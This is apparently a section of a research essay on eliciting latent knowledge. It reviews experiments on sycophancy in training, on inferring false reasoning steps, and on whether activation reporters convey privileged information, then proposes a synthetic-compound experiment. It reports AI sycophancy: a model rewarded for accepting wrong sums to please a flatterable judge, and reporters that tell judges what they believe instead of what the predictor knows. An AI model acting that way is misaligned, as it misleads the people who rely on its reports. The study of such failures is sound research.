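### Asking for a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* labels each training example with a description of its judge, then asks for the response that a better judge would want.

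In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model on political articles written with four different slants, each labelled with its slant. They then used the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. With that label, 64.8 per cent of the model's answers were even-handed, compared with about 50 per cent for models trained with no labels or with shuffled ones. But the model had scored 82 per cent before this training, so the labels undid only a little under half of the drop. The grading model was also closely related to the model that wrote the articles. The experiment tests neither reporter, because even-handedness isn't a fact about the world that a predictor could have learned.

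The other experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily the judge could be flattered. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label gave its value. At test time, the label described a judge who couldn't be flattered at all.

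| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show that six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to follow them, while the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

The reward also made the task easier than it looks. Whenever *s* is below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earns more than accepting it, so the model had plenty of practice with judges who rewarded the truth. The test called for a stricter version of a judge it had seen in training. The result is good evidence that a model can simulate a better judge when the label specifies one, but not much evidence about translation, since a perfect judge of one-digit sums knows nothing that people don't.

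### Finding the false step

In the Scientist AI, "X is true" is a latent variable whose probability the system has to infer. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Falet, Bengio and colleagues tested a small version of this idea on arguments. Each step of an argument has a hidden label, true or false, that the system has to infer.

An argument with 13 steps has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sets of labels. The search starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It tends to keep a flip that raises the probability the language model gives to the labels and the correct final answer together.

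On logic puzzles about invented creatures, the search labelled 91 to 96 per cent of the steps correctly, depending on the language model. Asking the same models directly which steps were true gave 54 to 69 per cent with the best form of question, even though those questions also included the final answer. The advantage was smaller in school mathematics, where the search scored 61 to 75 per cent and direct questions scored 57 to 70. One wrong calculation there makes the later ones wrong too, so finding the error isn't enough to repair the argument.

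The search needs the correct answer, which scientists don't have. Kim and colleagues therefore trained two models to reproduce the search's labels without seeing the answer, and the larger one was about 96 per cent accurate on the puzzles. For a theory, the observations could take the place of the answer. The search would look for the claims that have to be true for an optical reading of 60 to be likely.

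The puzzle results suggest that a model's probabilities can contain a better judgment than the one it gives when asked. This is close to latent knowledge, and extracting it is a form of translation. But the researchers planted most of the errors, and a careful reader could have checked every step, so a model that simulated a careful reader would have scored just as well.

None of the experiments in this section trains a model the way LawZero proposes, on data that separate claims from facts. No one seems to have published a comparison of reporters trained with and without a penalty on their size or running time.

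### Reporters that answer from their own knowledge

Some language models can describe another model's activations in words, which makes them reporters in the full sense. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these descriptions come from the activations at all.

The tests used simple facts, such as a country's currency. A reporter received the activations of a model that had read the country's name, and had to supply the currency. As a control, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the reporter the original text instead of the activations. With a Llama model, the reporter and the control both averaged 64 per cent. With a Ministral model, the reporter scored 61 per cent and the control 68. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a reporter has extracted anything from the other model except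 its input.

Li and colleagues then created cases where the two models had different knowledge. The reporters often answered from their own knowledge, including facts the predictor lacked. Nobody had rewarded them for pleasing people, but they had the essential fault of a human simulator, because they recovered the predictor's observations and inferred their own answers from them.

A better-designed test uses an answer available only to the predictor. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used models that had previously been taught a secret word that never appears in their outputs. An *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about activations, had to name the word. The paper compared five ways to measure the oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The best method was to list the possible words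 in advance and have the oracle score each one, which improved both its accuracy and its confidence estimates.

This experiment tests translation against a known right answer, though the answer is only one word long. Its most successful method also depends on the list, and nobody could draw up such a list for a truly new theory.

### The missing experiment

In the experiments with orbits, no reporter wrote a theory for judges to assess. In the experiments with language models, the answers were single words or steps that people could check. No experiment in this literature has combined a predictor that has learned a theory its judges don't know, a reporter that writes the theory down, and an independent record of what is true. An invented laboratory could supply all three.

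A computer program would generate perhaps 100,000 imaginary compounds from made-up parts and calculate what five instruments would read for each. A compound could lower the optical reading by lowering the blood marker, absorbing light, or glowing. The program's code would be the ground truth.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that when language models are given explanations to help them guess another model's answers, they largely ignore the explanations and rely on what they already know. On film reviews, their guesses matched the correct label nearly every time, whatever explanation they received, and an explicit instruction to imitate the other model didn't help. Judges who had read about real glowing compounds would likewise rely on that knowledge and spoil the experiment, so all the names in it should be invented.

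The predictor would train on readings from all five instruments. Researchers would then have to confirm that it had learned about the glow, since the orbit networks show that accurate forecasts aren't enough to establish this. They could look for an internal value that tracks glowing, switch it off, and check that the forecast for the optical reading returns to 100 while the forecasts for the other instruments stay the same.

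The judges, who could be people or language models, would get a manual that covers drugs and light absorption but not glowing. They would see only the optical readings and the compounds' structures. When a compound glows, most judges should conclude that the drug works.

Reporters would train only on compounds the judges got right. An activation oracle is a suitable starting point because, as Denamganaï explains, it trains on questions with known answers, and the judges' verdicts could serve as those answers. A second type of reporter could be the variant Lek and colleagues describe, which trains first on such questions and then on reconstructing the activations. Some reporters would have no penalty, others would be penalized for size, time or inconsistency, and one group would train on data in the Scientist AI's two formats.

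The test would use three kinds of compound:

| Compound | Truth | Predictor's theory | Judges' theory | Translator writes | Simulator writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs light | Absorption | Absorption | Absorption | Absorption | Absorption |
| Glows | Glow | Glow | Drug works | Glow | Drug works |
| Works, but looks like a glowing compound | Drug works | Glow | Drug works | Glow | Drug works |

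The last row is included because a theory can accurately report what the predictor learned and still be false. To create this case, researchers would leave every working drug that shares a part with the glowing compounds out of the predictor's data, so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. If they scored theories only against the truth, the simulator would get the better score on that row.

Each reporter would write one theory for a batch of compounds. A separate reader would use the theory to predict what the other four instruments will show for new compounds. The reader's agreement with the predictor's forecasts would measure honesty, and its agreement with the program would measure truth. The reader would also make predictions without any theory, as a baseline, and would work with shuffled names. Using new compounds matters because explanations may fit only the cases they came from, as those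 of the Neural Theorizer's rival did.

Two further controls would help identify a simulator. Researchers could train a second predictor on optical readings alone, which can't distinguish a glow from a working drug, and train a reporter for it on the same verdicts. A translator should leave open whether the drug works, while a simulator would still write "the drug works". Researchers could also teach the reporter, but not the predictor, about a fourth mechanism. If that mechanism appeared in the theories, the reporter would be writing from its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' reporters did.

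The experiment would need many runs. If one run in ten produces a simulator, nine runs, the number in the experiment with sums, would have about a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of producing none. Thirty runs would reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. This should be affordable, because the predictor can be small and the reporters can start from an open language model of modest size. Human judges would probably cost more than the computing.

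In the easiest version, the reporter has learned a word for glowing from unrelated text and only has to apply it in cases where no judge would. A harder version would remove the word, so the reporter would have to describe the effect, perhaps as "compounds with this part change the optical reading and no other". In the hardest version, the predictor's internal values wouldn't correspond to the program's three mechanisms at all, and the researchers would first have to decide what an honest theory would look like.
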